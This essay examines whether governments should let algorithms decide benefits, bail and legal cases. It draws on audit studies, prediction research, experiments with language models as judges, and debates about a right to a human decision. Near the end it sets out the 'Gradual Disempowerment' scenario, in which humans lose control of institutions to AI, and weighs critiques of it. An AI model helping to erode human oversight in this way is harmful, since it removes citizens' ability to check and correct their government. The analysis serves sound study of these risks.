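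The British government had not taken a side by the start of December. Its reply to the committee was due on 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from campaigners and academics to the prime minister, complains that no reply had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

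### Do these devices change what organisations do?

There is little evidence, and most of it concerns whether organisations complete the paperwork. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that found bias also had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to it.

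The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from audits that the companies had not requested. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that, within months, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Five companies are a small sample, and the three may have been planning improvements anyway, but the difference suggests that being named contributed to the improvement.

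Unlike those companies, a benefits agency has no customers to lose, because its claimants cannot go elsewhere. Publicity therefore has to put pressure on it through politicians and courts. Robodebt continued for years after the press and outside experts had criticised it.

An agency can also act on its own tests if somebody has the authority to stop the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that Amsterdam had built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted experts and a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the idea, and adjusted the model after finding bias. When officials tried the model on real applications in 2023, bias reappeared in a different form, and the city abandoned the model.

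## Should humans still decide when the algorithm is more accurate?

If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials, that is a good reason to let it make routine decisions, as long as people agree on what counts as a mistake. Accuracy matters less when people disagree about the goal, or when the person affected should be able to argue with whoever decides. Greater accuracy also doesn't settle whether a government should hand over thousands of decisions one at a time, even if it has a good reason for each.

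### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate about experts and formulas in the 1950s. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways to turn facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert makes the prediction by thinking the facts over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces it.

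Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies. When the two are equally accurate, a formula can still be the better choice because it usually costs less than an expert.

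These studies compare ways of combining the same facts, whereas a case worker can also gather new ones, for instance by phoning Leila's employer.

Human judges are less consistent than their written reasons suggest, according to research reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Asylum seekers' chances vary greatly from judge to judge, even when courts assign cases at random. American federal courts say they weigh up to 13 factors to decide whether shoppers would confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to affect the result. In one bail experiment, a rule with two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Even several pages of written reasons can therefore fail to show what decided a case.

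### The bail study

The best-known evidence in favour of an algorithm comes from a 2018 study of American bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss. The judges had to decide whether to release or jail defendants before trial, and by law could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

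Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could not assume they would have behaved like released people with similar records, because a judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later did. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court or commit an offence. A strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100, and 13 do. Researchers can use the model to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail, then check the records of the other 70. If only 9 of those missed court or committed an offence, the model's choices gave a better result than the strict judge's with the same number of people jailed. For defendants whom even the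 most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to test a range of assumptions.

They found that the model could have cut crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A second model, trained to imitate the judges, would have reduced crime more than the judges did. This suggests that judges would do better if they applied their own usual standards consistently.

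These gains come from simulations, and they depend partly on what the judges were trying to achieve. In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting risk, and found that an algorithm would improve on their decisions where they made those errors. Whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs the harm of crime against the harm of jailing people.

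Courts also mostly use much simpler tools than Kleinberg's model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUC scores between 0.64 and 0.73. Given one defendant who will offend and one who will not, a tool with those scores ranks the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Dane County risk score, which did worse than the judge, tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. An agency therefore has to test the tool it plans to use, because good results from another tool prove little about its own.

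### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A trial court had convicted a military commander of helping others commit war crimes. The experiment varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. It also varied whether the commander seemed sympathetic, which should have made no legal difference.

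When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction in all 25 runs and the unsympathetic commander's in 24 of 25. All the judges upheld the unsympathetic commander's conviction, but only about 40% upheld the sympathetic commander's. Each group had only a few judges, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents. Tests with many other models gave largely the same result.

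Law students in the earlier experiment had decided much like GPT-4o. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also described an experiment in which models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

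*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a similar rigidity in three language models, which it compares with ordinary people and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, while the human participants balanced the two. A model told to apply the 2,000-euro limit might refuse Leila, but the same model might pay her if told to be fair. The agency would have to choose the instruction, and it could not make that choice by measuring accuracy.

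Some weaknesses of language models are probably temporary. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals board. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, but the models' written judgments contained errors serious enough to fail a candidate. Newer models write and reason much better. The models' rigidity may last longer, because developers would first have to decide whether it is a fault.

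### The argument against a right to a human decision

The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* against a general right to have a human decide. Huq considers arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, from the state's duty to reason about individuals, and from wider harms to society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a right that covers every kind of decision.

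One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate and left more bad pipes in the ground.

Huq also doubts that human decisions are reliably more dignified or better explained. Police often stop people without giving explicit reasons, and the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case. A claimant may feel more humiliated when a hurried stranger judges her life than when a program does.

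Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely to be ineligible really are. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equal treatment. Leila would rely mostly on due process, because even a perfectly calibrated model would wrongly refuse about 20 of every 100 people with that rating, and she could be one of them.

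The law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and adds that a fair test compares the algorithm with the human process a government actually has. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that officials get tired, forget things, hold prejudices and fall into groupthink. They want governments to automate case by case, where this would demonstrably improve on current practice.

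This is a sensible test, but an agency can make it too easy to pass. If the agency gives its case workers only ninety seconds per claim, almost any system will look good next to them. It should also compare the system with what its case workers could achieve if it spent the same money on them.

Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity. But he wants the law to do more for human agency, and thinks having a person in the loop is no longer enough.

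### Someone who can answer back

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that a judge whom one can answer back is valuable, even if a machine would be more accurate. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) think that people who favor algorithms because of human failings overlook the special moral and emotional considerations in decisions about people. Posner wants a human to decide the closest cases "so we can argue about it", despite the models' good results.

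Language models can also argue for their decisions, but the reasons they give may not explain those decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines an AI system that accurately predicts how a good judge would decide, but does so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Someone could rebut the system's stated reasons without challenging what produced the result. The trademark cases suggest that human judges have a milder form of the same problem.

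Nevada's employment department planned to use AI to prepare rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling for a human referee to review. If the referee agreed, they would sign it. If not, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the difference. The claimant would still have had a hearing, but the referee might have signed reasons they had not worked out themselves.

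The value of answering back depends on having a real chance to do so. Someone who receives a standard letter from an official she will never meet loses little if a machine makes the decision more accurately, but she loses much more if a machine replaces the person who hears her appeal. The argument is therefore stronger for keeping humans in hearings, sentencing and child custody cases than for keeping them in the first assessment of a routine claim.

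### Accuracy when the goal is in dispute

Suppose 1,000 people claim housing benefit and 90 of them are not entitled to it. The agency can set the same model to refuse claims at a low risk score or only at a high one.

| | Refuse at a low score | Refuse at a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 100 | 50 |
| Entitled people refused | 30 | 5 |
| People paid without being entitled | 20 | 45 |
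| Correct decisions | 95% | 95% |

Both settings are equally accurate, but the low setting wrongly refuses six times as many people, so we cannot choose between them on accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about bail, where a strict judge and a lenient one may differ only in which errors they prefer.

Choosing an AI model can also mean choosing a policy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have long disagreed about this, so neither model was plainly wrong. But an agency that switched suppliers could change its policy without anyone voting for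 the change.

A legislature could set the goal and leave the algorithm to apply it. This works for the choice between overpayments and wrongful refusals, as long as the legislature states its choice openly. It works less well where people discover what they value by arguing about cases, as they often do in sentencing. Huq accepts that humans may be better at fundamental choices about values.

### One error, many cases

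Human case workers at a large agency make many different mistakes. One may distrust students and another may misread payslips, so a claimant refused by one may do better with another. A single model that replaces them all may make fewer mistakes in total, but it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case.

For example, case workers might wrongly refuse 8% of entitled claimants, whatever their pay pattern. A model might wrongly refuse only 4%, but they would all be people with irregular pay, who would be refused every time they applied. Even though the model makes half as many errors, a legislature could reasonably prefer the scattered ones, or refuse to use the model until the problem is fixed. But repeated errors are also easier to find and correct together, as the Robodebt class action showed, so the risk of them is a reason to check for them rather than to always keep the case workers.

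A second model may not be much of a safeguard. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models from different companies grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the human graders did, but their shared pattern of grading differed from human judgement. Models can also disagree sharply, as the contract experiment shows, so an agency would have to test whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes.

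### Which decisions do people want humans to make?

Many people prefer a human to decide even when an algorithm does better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish this from a weaker preference for humans among people who lack clear evidence about which is more accurate. Better information might change the second group's minds, but not necessarily the minds of those who value a human decision for its own sake.

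Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. A virtual appointment can still be with a human doctor, so the survey is weak evidence about whether a human or an algorithm should make the diagnosis.

People also accept automation readily in some settings. Coglianese's example is eBay, which has an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have needed it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere, and their disputes are mostly about purchases. Their satisfaction doesn't show that people would want disputes over a benefit they need to pay the rent handled the same way.

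Huq expects attitudes to change, since what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation. That is a stronger reason to avoid writing today's preferences permanently into law than to ignore them now, because people who regard a decision as illegitimate may appeal it, evade it or stop applying for help.

### When each handover makes sense

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tried to seize power. States serve their people partly because people vote, but also because states need them to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Police officers and clerks can refuse an order they find intolerable. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can listen to them less. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of the government's work, other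 states could end up in a similar position.

Competition would make this hard to resist, because companies and countries that insisted on human decisions would fall behind. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence politics and culture in its favour. In the milder version of the scenario, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Reviewing the systems' work may require more AI. In the worst version, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, and humanity could die out. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

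Leila's agency could take a small part in such a process without making any obvious mistake. It might automate approvals, then refusals, then appeals, and finally forecasts of the cost of rule changes. Each step might pass Coglianese's test. But if a new minister then wanted to average incomes over a year, she would have to rely on the system to forecast the effects, and nobody left in the ministry could check the forecast. Comparing the machine with officials one decision at a time does not account for the loss of people who know how to do the work without it.

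Governments have started using AI for advice and drafting. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. That August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. In September Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys have found that most American federal judges use AI in some capacity. People could still reject the system's output in all these cases, so these cases are evidence that governments want AI's help, not that governments have lost control.

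*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving quickly, though, so the assumption that institutions would fail to respond may be more doubtful. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI to take over many tasks without overturning the economic and political order. On that view, even if AI did nearly all the work, people would still take part in the economy as owners and consumers.

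The benefit scandals partly support both sides. Australia and the Netherlands eventually ended the schemes, which shows that institutions can correct themselves. But they did so because lawyers, judges, journalists and politicians outside the agencies understood what had gone wrong and could act on it. If those people came to rely on the same models as the agencies, they might miss the same errors.

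An agency can have its staff decide a sample of claims without the system each year to check whether they could still take over from it. If they no longer can, the agency will have to keep using the system even if it stops being the more accurate option.
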